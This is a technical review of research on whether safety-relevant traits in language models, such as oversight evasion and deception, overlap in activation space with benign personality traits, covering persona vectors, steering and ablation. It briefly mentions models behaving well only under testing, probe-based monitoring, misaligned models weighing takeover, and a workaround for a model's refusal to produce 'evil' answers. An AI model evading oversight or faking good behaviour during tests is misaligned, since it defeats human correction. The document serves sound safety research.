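# Are safety-critical dispositions geometrically entangled with benign traits inside language models?

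## Traits as directions in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Certain directions in the space of those numbers track traits such as how agreeable the model is, how readily it flatters, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Developers would like to reduce the dangerous traits without changing the others, which is possible only if the dangerous traits can be separated from the rest. The question is whether dispositions that matter for safety, above all resistance to human oversight, are entangled with harmless traits, and whether they are more entangled with harmless traits than those traits are with one another.

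### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its contents at one layer and one token are an activation, written $h$ below.

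Whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so a vector that a researcher adds from outside reaches later layers the same way the model's own signals do. The individual entries of the list mean little by themselves, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions, which usually involve many entries.

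### Why properties show up as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that early language models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if there were a gender direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that directions are the natural format for neural networks, because most of their computation consists of linear maps. A neuron can pick out a property stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to unpack.

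*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simplified model of language to prove that learning to predict the next token produces linear structure. But the proof covers only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, and most work on character traits uses the middle layers. The evidence for linear structure in those layers is empirical, and finding it depends on looking for the right property. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, simple classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at reading off whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate when researchers asked instead whether the stone was "mine" or "yours". Some properties aren't linear at all. Several models, for example, encode the days of the week as a circle. Researchers therefore have to check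 whether each model has a usable direction for a trait such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction, modification or shutdown).

### Superposition: why some overlap is expected everywhere

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Networks appear to use this to represent more properties, or "features", than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with no two at right angles.

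The price is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with strength $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one. Reading off feature $j$ by projecting onto its direction gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The second term is contamination from every other active feature that overlaps with $j$. If two directions have a cosine of 0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and the second feature is active at strength 5, the first will seem to be present at strength 1 even when it is absent. Networks can filter out much of this noise with their nonlinear steps, but a purely linear readout can't, and most of the tools for studying traits are linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the extreme case of two sparse features sharing one dimension, where a simple nonlinear decoder recovers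 both almost perfectly but the best linear one leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Features can overlap because they occur together, as well as because of crowding. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to encode which words occur in passages of internet text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the interference between them helped the networks, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. If warmth and agreeableness go together in human writing, one would expect a model to store them close together for the same reason. This kind of overlap is probably harder to remove than overlap from crowding, since it helps the model. It also makes it difficult to adjust one feature alone. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) connects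 it with the "off-target" effects that researchers report when they try.

### Finding the direction for a trait

The standard recipe is the difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of responses from the same model, $D^+$ where it shows the trait and $D^-$ where it doesn't, records the activations at some layer $\ell$, averages within each set and subtracts:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x).$$

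Features that the two sets share, such as topic, language and grammar, cancel out, leaving the differences between them, including unintended ones. If the rude answers in a dataset are also shorter, the "rudeness" vector will partly represent brevity.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the work of Chen and colleagues, automated the recipe so that it needs only a trait's name and a description in plain English. Later papers that reuse the pipeline spell out its steps:

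1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), a set of questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. For "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction.
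3. A second model acts as judge and scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Answers that fall below 50 on either score drop out.
4. For each remaining answer the researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of the response, then takes the difference in means. The result is a persona vector, one per layer.
5. Someone picks the layer. *Persona Matters* took the one about halfway up the model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried several layers at several strengths and looked for the largest change in behaviour.

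Anthropic focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers when its instructions contained the word "evil", which left $D^+$ empty. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model (a copy with some further training), and it worked in the original. The original model therefore had the direction, but safety training had blocked the usual way of finding it. This complicates comparisons between dangerous and harmless traits, because the method is most likely to need special handling for the dangerous ones.

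A vector found this way can be fairly reproducible. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for one behaviour separately on each half of its examples, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.82. A more elaborate regression method reached only 0.29 on the same data. But a reproducible vector need not be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for small interventions, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on a model's output. If adding $v_0$ has no effect on the later layers, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$ but points in a different direction.

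In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted trait vectors from successive snapshots of one model during its initial training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could already push the finished model toward the trait. Drawing conclusions about behaviour from the angle between two trait vectors therefore requires a separate argument.

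### Reading, steering, ablating

With a direction in hand, a researcher can do three things. One is to read the trait off the activations with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold:

$$\text{trait present if } w \cdot h + b > 0.$$

The weights $w$ can be the persona vector itself or come from training a classifier on labelled examples. Anthropic found that activity along the evil vector rises before the model starts an evil answer, so a monitor could in principle flag the answer in advance. A working probe shows only that the information is available at that layer. The network may not use that information, so Shi and colleagues place probing near the bottom of their scale of evidence.

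Steering tests for use. It adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

If the behaviour changes, the direction is enough to produce that change. The steering strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and found that as $\alpha$ increases, expression of the trait typically rises, peaks at a modest strength and then falls, while coherence and relevance steadily worsen.

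Ablation asks the opposite question: does the behaviour survive without the direction? It deletes whatever part of the activation lies along $v$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

Researchers usually delete the direction at every layer and every token, as *From Directions to Cones* (2025) does, so that no layer can add it back. A sensible control is to repeat the test with a random direction. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* deleted its direction, the behaviour survived in only 9 cases in one half of the data and 5 in the other, so the direction accounted for most of the behaviour but not all.

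These formulas show how overlap between directions could do damage. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along one unit-length direction moves the reading along another by $0.3\alpha$ if their cosine is 0.3. Ablating the first direction also removes part of the second. This overlap is geometric entanglement. Developers care about functional entanglement, where changing one trait changes another behaviour. The arithmetic suggests that geometric entanglement should lead to functional entanglement, but the arithmetic holds only at the layer where the intervention happens. The computation after that layer is nonlinear, so it can remove the effect of an overlap or couple two directions that were orthogonal.

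### Which traits count as safety-critical

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in some way across many situations. That makes it different from a piece of knowledge or a skill. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast as what a system can do against what it tends to do. The difference has a mathematical side. More of a skill never hurts, so standard test theory has the chance of success rise steadily with ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model tendencies with a hill instead. Up to a scaling factor, a system with tendency $\theta$ succeeds at a task with probability

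$$\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how steep it is, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ mark the lower and upper ends of the acceptable range. Offered a sure \$10, an even chance of \$30 or a 1% chance of \$500, a reckless agent chooses badly and so does a timid one. For many traits, then, the aim is to bring the model into a range, and driving the trait to zero would be a mistake.

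Steering experiments also show the distinction between tendencies and knowledge. Bas and Novak compared steering with telling the same model how to behave, and scored the results out of 100. Steering did slightly better for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception and power-seeking (71.3 against 69.4), but far worse for impersonating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They interpret this to mean that adding a vector can amplify a tendency already in the model but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life. The scores measure only how strongly the trait came through, and average coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3 under steering, so the results are weak support for steering as a practical tool. They are more convincing as evidence that tendencies and knowledge respond differently to steering.

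Safety-critical dispositions are those that could cause serious harm or defeat human control. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) lists desirable traits that include honesty, corrigibility and resistance to power-seeking, and the opposites of these make a reasonable core list. Oversight evasion, the tendency to avoid or undermine monitoring, correction or shutdown, belongs at the top and is the hardest to study from outputs alone. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a sample of outputs doesn't determine the disposition behind them, and the obvious example is a model that behaves well only during testing. Benign traits include extraversion and openness.

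Many traits fall between safety-critical and benign. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is the usual example. Zeng and colleagues group it with sarcasm and hyperbole as a surface style, while Bas and Novak classify it as misalignment, along with deception. Even an ordinary trait like risk aversion can matter when the stakes are high. *persona cartography charting language model personality*, a LessWrong post, suggests that a misaligned but risk-averse model should prefer making a deal with humans to attempting a takeover. The result of any comparison between the two groups therefore depends on how a researcher classifies these traits.

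### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that safety-critical dispositions are "entangled" has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that these dispositions overlap with other traits. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), which tests how steering a model during training affects its safety, suggests that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Given superposition and correlated training data, the weaker claim is very likely true. It means that any intervention on a model's character needs a safety check afterwards.

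The strong claim is that safety-critical dispositions overlap with benign traits more than benign traits overlap with each other. With cosine as a simple measure of overlap, $S$ as the set of safety-critical traits and $B$ as the set of benign ones, it says

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{s \in S,\; b \in B} |\cos(v_s, v_b)| \;>\; \operatorname*{mean}_{b \neq b' \in B} |\cos(v_b, v_{b'})|.$$

The same claim can be made about behaviour by replacing the cosines with measured side effects. Both versions need the right-hand side, which is the baseline among ordinary traits. Measuring only how much refusal or deception overlaps with other traits tests the weak claim. The baseline may not be low. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found that steering one ordinary personality trait shifts others even after they forced the vectors to right angles.

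The choice of traits can also bias the comparison. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared sets of trait vectors across three model families. The vectors from two established personality frameworks, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs, were nearly independent, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of separate directions in a set) of 97–99% of the maximum. A third set, which followed no such framework, reached only 85%. Psychologists spent decades refining the Big Five so that its traits would be distinct. Nobody has done that for deception, power-seeking and oversight evasion, so a list of safety-critical traits could look unusually entangled merely because of how its traits were chosen.

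## How entanglement is measured and what each measure can show

Some measures of entanglement compare directions inside the model, and others compare the model's behaviour before and after an intervention. The two kinds often disagree, so a claim that two traits are entangled means little unless we know which measure was used and what value to expect by chance.

### Cosine between directions

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two trait vectors:

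$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about 19 standard deviations from zero, too far for chance to explain. But an overlap that is statistically significant can still make little practical difference. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.3, subtracting the shared part from one of them leaves $\sqrt{1-0.3^2} \approx 0.95$ of its length.

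The useful baseline for a cosine between, say, deception and warmth is the typical cosine between two benign traits. Random vectors are too easy a baseline to beat, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and trait vectors come from the same model and usually from similar prompts. If trait vectors were spread over only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 would occasionally occur in a large set of pairs. Directions for concepts of the same kind can also overlap heavily. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a mean cosine of 0.50 among directions for 20 languages, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 among the components that made different steering vectors unsafe.

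### Overlap between subspaces

One direction may not capture a trait. A researcher can instead take $k$ directions at right angles to one another, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and compare two such subspaces by

$$\Omega(U_a, U_b) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big\|U_a^{\top} U_b\big\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two subspaces. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces score $k/d$ on average.

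*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this measure to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 5,120 dimensions. The model processed the same text twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. The differences between the two passes gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 0.00078.

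That ratio is not decisive, because the same procedure gave 0.801 for differences in writing style and 0.455 for differences in topic, or roughly 1,000 and 580 times chance. Nearly any meaningful contrast will exceed the overlap of random subspaces by a factor of hundreds. Nadaf therefore compared persona with style directly, using eight-dimensional subspaces pooled across the domains, and found an overlap of 0.182. Nadaf then pooled the persona and style subspaces, shuffled the labels and recomputed the overlap. The true labels gave an unusually low value compared with the shuffled ones, so persona and style are distinct, though far from orthogonal. The same test would suit a comparison of safety-critical with benign traits because it checks whether the label makes any difference, but it needs enough traits. With four of each kind, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest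 possible p-value is about 0.014.

### Transfer of a probe

Researchers can also train a linear probe on trait $A$ and test it on trait $B$. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example with trait $B$ above a random example without it:

$$\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} = \Pr\big(w_A \cdot h_B^{+} > w_A \cdot h_B^{-}\big).$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and a score well below 0.5 means that the traits overlap with opposite signs. If the readings in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score equals $\Phi\big(w_A \cdot \delta_B / \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\big)$, where $\delta_B$ is the difference in means for trait $B$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Transfer therefore depends on both the angle and the noise in the readings. Suppose $w_A$ has length 1, $\delta_B$ has length 10, and their cosine is 0.3. The probe then scores 0.98, almost perfect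 transfer, when $\sigma = 1$, but only 0.66 when $\sigma = 5$.

Good transfer shows that one readout picks up both traits, which matters for monitoring. But the probe may be detecting something else that both datasets share, such as longer answers. Poor transfer is ambiguous too, because the probe may not have learned trait $A$ properly, in which case it would transfer badly to any trait. For example, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, trained a small neural network to read harmfulness from the activations of a model that screens images and text. Its accuracy was 91.3% on a random split of the data but 33.4% on groups of examples excluded from its training, about the same as guessing among its three categories.

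Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider linear readouts trained on only some combinations of concepts. They prove that these readouts can work on every other combination, and give the same answers whichever valid training set was used, only if the directions for different concepts are orthogonal. By analogy, a deception probe trained mostly on formal answers could fail on casual ones if the directions for deception and formality overlap. The proof assumes an idealised training setup and the experiments use image models, so the result is only suggestive for character traits in language models.

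### Why orthogonal directions can still be linked

Two directions can be orthogonal while the readings along them rise and fall together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between readings along $u$ and $v$ is

$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}\Sigma u)(v^{\top}\Sigma v)}}.$$

If a two-dimensional activation has uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ are orthogonal, but the readings along them correlate at 0.8. Each reading has variance $(9+1)/2 = 5$, and their covariance is $(9-1)/2 = 4$. They correlate because both include the first coordinate, which varies much more than the second. Conversely, the directions $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $(1,-3)/\sqrt{10}$ have a cosine of −0.8, but their readings are uncorrelated.

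The correlation matters most for monitoring. In the first example, a detector for one trait would tend to fire whenever the other was present, even though the two directions are at right angles. Steering by adding a multiple of $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, by contrast, does not change the reading along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, at least at that layer. One way to correct the cosine is whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The cosine between two readouts then equals the correlation between their readings.

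Later layers can link orthogonal directions even if their readings don't correlate. To a first approximation, adding $\alpha v_A$ at one layer changes the reading of trait $B$ further on by

$$\Delta_B \approx \alpha\, r_B^{\top} J v_A,$$

where $r_B$ is the readout for $B$ at the later layer and the matrix $J$ describes how small changes pass through the layers in between. Nothing requires $J$ to preserve right angles.

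$J$ also changes from one input to the next. For example, a neuron might output $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are readings along orthogonal directions. Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $a$ is 0 but raises the output from 0 to 1 when $a$ is 1, so the second trait's influence depends on the first. Most transformers also rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as the activation increases the total length by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so rescaling shrinks every other reading to 71% of its previous value. Effects like these could explain why Bhandari and colleagues still saw interference after making their personality vectors orthogonal.

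### Change in untargeted behaviour

Since angles at one layer leave so much open, many researchers steer the model and measure what else changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, do this with 18 datasets covering matters such as refusal, bias, sycophancy and moral judgement. They define entanglement as the root-mean-square change across every dataset that the steering wasn't meant to affect:

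$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $P$ is the set of untargeted datasets and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$. They leave the changes in raw points. Dividing by the room left for improvement would make a one-point change from 99% count as much as a change from 0% to 100%.

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but the resulting score doesn't show whether a behaviour gained or lost. Averaging also hides whether the change is concentrated in a few behaviours or spread across many. A 30-point collapse in one of nine behaviours scores 10, and so does a 10-point shift in all nine. Anyone worried about oversight evasion would want to distinguish these cases, and can do so because Siu and colleagues also break their results down by model, method and kind of behaviour.

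The chance level is above zero because squaring makes noise positive. If a behaviour appears in half of a model's answers and a researcher samples 200 answers before steering and 200 after, the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a vector with no effect would score about 5. A random vector of the same length gives a fairer baseline, since it also includes the general damage from disturbing the activations.

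### Selectivity

Selectivity asks whether an intervention hits its target harder than it hits what it should leave alone. If $m_T$ is the score on the target and $m_R$ the score on the behaviour to retain, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \big(m_T^{\text{before}} - m_T^{\text{after}}\big) - \big(m_R^{\text{before}} - m_R^{\text{after}}\big).$$

An intervention scores zero if it does nothing or if it damages both equally. The term has another meaning in the literature on probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, uses it for a probe's score minus the score of a control probe, which does not measure side effects.

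Experiments on demographic attributes show how much selectivity can vary. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating a gender direction in Mistral-7B lowered the rate of gender-related content by 0.169 and barely changed the rate of race-related content (+0.004). In another model, ablating race lowered race-related content by 0.130 but also lowered age-related content by 0.104. Ablating gender there lowered age-related content by 0.128 and gender-related content by only 0.030, so selectivity was negative. Since ablation can be this unselective even for attributes that aren't dangerous dispositions, one failure to remove deception cleanly from one model wouldn't show that deception is unusually entangled.

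Averaging over many behaviours can hide one bad side effect, so *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measures selectivity as the damage to the target task minus the worst damage to any control task. This stricter score still loses information. Disabling parts of a Llama model that handle digits did 0.545 of damage to the target task and at most 0.014 to any control task, for a selectivity of 0.531. For dates, the figures were 1.206 and 0.721, for a selectivity of 0.485. The two scores are close and both count as "clean", yet the second intervention damaged one control task more than half as much as its target. Both damage figures should therefore be reported alongside their difference.

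*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a similar score for steering meant to increase a trait. A judge compares steered and unsteered answers and decides which puts more weight on the target value, then does the same for each of the other values. The "net steering effect" is the steered answers' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the others. Each win rate is 50% when steering has no effect, and a net effect of zero means that steering raises the target value no more than it raises the others on average.

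### Whether geometry predicts side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, ran the broadest test of whether angles predict side effects. They listed 67 behaviours and found vectors that worked for 47 to 52 of them in each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then steered with each vector at five strengths and had another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically reliable side effect. The median reliable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

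Cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in steering side effects, and the best of several variants reached 23%. Part of the problem is that cosine is symmetric and side effects aren't. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly. Cosine with the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the actual effect on refusal, so being orthogonal to that direction is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

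Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better when they accounted for the layers in between. From ordinary text, they estimated a matrix $W$ that carries activations from the steered layer to a layer four or five further on, and they predicted the side effect as $r_B^{\top} W v_A$. Among the 10% of effects that this method ranked largest, it got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. For a new vector, the predicted profile of side effects correlated with the measured one at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine. Two halves of the measured data correlated with each other at 0.83 or more, so most of the predictable structure remains unexplained. A real weakness is that the scores come from an AI judge, and blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours that the researchers checked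 most closely.

Park and colleagues give a smaller but starker example. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a few active features from a long list, to look for features whose removal would suppress a guard model's internal signal for implicit toxicity. They compared each candidate's direction with the model's average activation on harmless inputs. Removing a feature with a cosine of 0.129 to that average suppressed the toxicity signal but also made the model's internal classifier label every harmless input as toxic. Removing a feature with a cosine of 0.833, or an average of ten features with a cosine of 0.870, suppressed the signal and left all the harmless inputs correctly labelled. Removing random features had no effect. These results cover only a few directions in one model, and overlap with an average activation isn't quite the same as overlap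 with a benign trait, but they show that a low cosine doesn't guarantee selective removal. Nadaf's work on a misaligned persona supports this, since a direction about 99% distinct from the ability to portray bad characters still couldn't be removed selectively.

Geometry better predicts how well steering will work on its own target. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to push individual autoencoder features to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features needed a weaker push when many others pointed in similar directions. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength reached −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B. Geometric measures separated easily steered features from the rest with an AUROC of 0.610 to 0.822, depending on the model and layer. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and near the end of the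 network, and it disappeared among the responsive features of Qwen3-8B.

Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. If they are right, steering crowded features might also cause more side effects, but they leave testing this to future work.

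In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested trait vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to make a vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Vectors made from different styles of prompt pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. The cosine between two trait vectors can therefore change with the wording of the prompts while the vectors' effects on behaviour stay much the same.

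### A design that would test the strong claim

To test whether safety-critical dispositions are more entangled with benign traits than benign traits are with each other, a researcher would first fix a list of each and match the lists on whatever might affect the result: how broad each trait is, how reproducible its vector is, and how often the unsteered model shows it. The researcher could put borderline traits such as sycophancy in a separate group, or check whether moving them between lists changes the result.

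Every vector should come from the same kind of prompts, the same layers and the same version of the model. If the safety-trained model refuses to produce examples of a dangerous trait, as gpt-oss-20b did for "evil", the researcher should use the same workaround for the benign traits as for the dangerous one. Otherwise, any difference between the dangerous and benign traits might only reflect how the researcher obtained the vectors.

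The steering strengths also need care. Traits differ greatly in how easily they respond. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which many behaviours didn't respond at any layer or strength, and some moved the wrong way. If a power-seeking vector needs twice the push of an extraversion vector to have the same effect, it will probably cause more side effects for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore choose a separate strength $\alpha_i$ for each trait so that its own score rises by the same amount $\tau$, and measure side effects at that point. With $\Delta_{ij}$ as the change in trait $j$ when steering trait $i$, and $B$ as the set of benign traits,

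$$E(i) = \sqrt{\operatorname*{mean}_{j \in B,\; j \neq i} \Delta_{ij}^2} \qquad \text{with } \alpha_i \text{ such that } \Delta_{ii} = \tau.$$

The strong claim predicts a higher average $E$ for the safety-critical traits than for the benign ones. Both groups must be measured on the same benign behaviours, because Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour affected. Since side effects are asymmetric, a second comparison should steer only benign traits and test whether safety behaviours move more than other benign behaviours, relative to how much each normally varies. This second comparison is the relevant one for a developer who only wants to make a model friendlier.

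Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of each effect comes from disturbing the model at all. A direction that represents something meaningful but unrelated is a stricter control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used both controls when moving a misalignment direction from one model into another. With the misalignment direction, 3.55% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.38% for a sentiment direction of the same length, 0.90% for a random one and 0.55% with no steering. For ablation, a fair control would delete a direction that carries as much of a typical activation's squared length as the trait's direction does. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions carries only about 0.02%, so deleting it is almost certain to be harmless.

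Studies should check separately for the effects of answer length and detail. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects in their data. If dangerous traits made a model wordier, they could look entangled with every benign trait that also makes it wordier. After accounting for length and detail, researchers could shuffle the labels "safety-critical" and "benign" to test whether any remaining gap between the two groups is larger than chance. The gap should also appear in several families of models.

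The same data partly fit this design, since the 67 behaviours include a safety group. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to take more initiative reliably changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9. That is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts, but the comparison covers only two hand-picked behaviours in one model, and the researchers set the steering strengths by how far they could push before the text broke down. Detecting harmful intent is also very different from resisting oversight.

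## How far ordinary personality traits overlap

Estimates of how much harmless traits interfere with one another vary widely. When Bhandari and colleagues steered a model to be more agreeable, its extraversion changed by about two-thirds as much as its agreeableness. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, combined the same two traits in a different model and found interference of about a tenth. Differences in method probably explain more of this gap than differences between the models.

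### Steering the Big Five

The Big Five traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B along a direction for each trait, reusing a method from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025). That earlier paper took differences in means from thousands of dialogues labelled high or low on each trait and combined the results across layers. It used the highest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5.

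The steered models answered an interview version of a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect on a trait is its average score under positive steering minus its average under negative steering, so the largest possible effect is 4. The researchers tested the original vectors and five ways of reducing their overlap. The figures below are for Llama.

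| Method | How it changes the vectors | Largest cosine left | Cosine with original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | above 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft whitening | Moves all five apart together, in principle only partly | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Gram–Schmidt | Subtracts from each vector its overlap with earlier ones | below 10⁻⁸ | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Selective projection | Subtracts only overlaps above 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
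| Soft projection | Subtracts half of each overlap above 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Full orthonormalisation | Moves all five apart together until they are at right angles | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The last column, which the paper calls "signal retention", appears to be a cosine, since its values go as low as −1. Soft whitening was almost identical to full orthonormalisation, so there were effectively five conditions. Gram–Schmidt exactly reversed at least one vector, and steering Llama towards conscientiousness or extraversion then lowered the trait by about 3 points. The researchers attribute this to the order in which the procedure handles the traits. A simpler explanation is that the usual algorithm leaves the sign of each vector arbitrary.

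None of these methods made the traits behave independently. Steering Llama for openness with the original vectors changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 in the opposite direction. After full orthonormalisation, the target effect was 2.9 and the largest side effect was 3.0. Averaged over the five steered traits, the largest side effect fell from 3.08 to 2.86 in Llama and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral, while the target effects hardly changed.

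The average side effect is a more useful baseline than the largest, which reflects only the worst of four. After full orthonormalisation, the average side effect in Llama was 69% of the average target effect. It was also 69% in Ministral, excluding the neuroticism vector, which barely affected neuroticism in that model. Individual pairs varied widely. In Llama, steering for extraversion changed conscientiousness only 13% as much as it changed extraversion, whereas steering for openness changed extraversion slightly more than it changed openness.

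### What orthonormalising leaves in place

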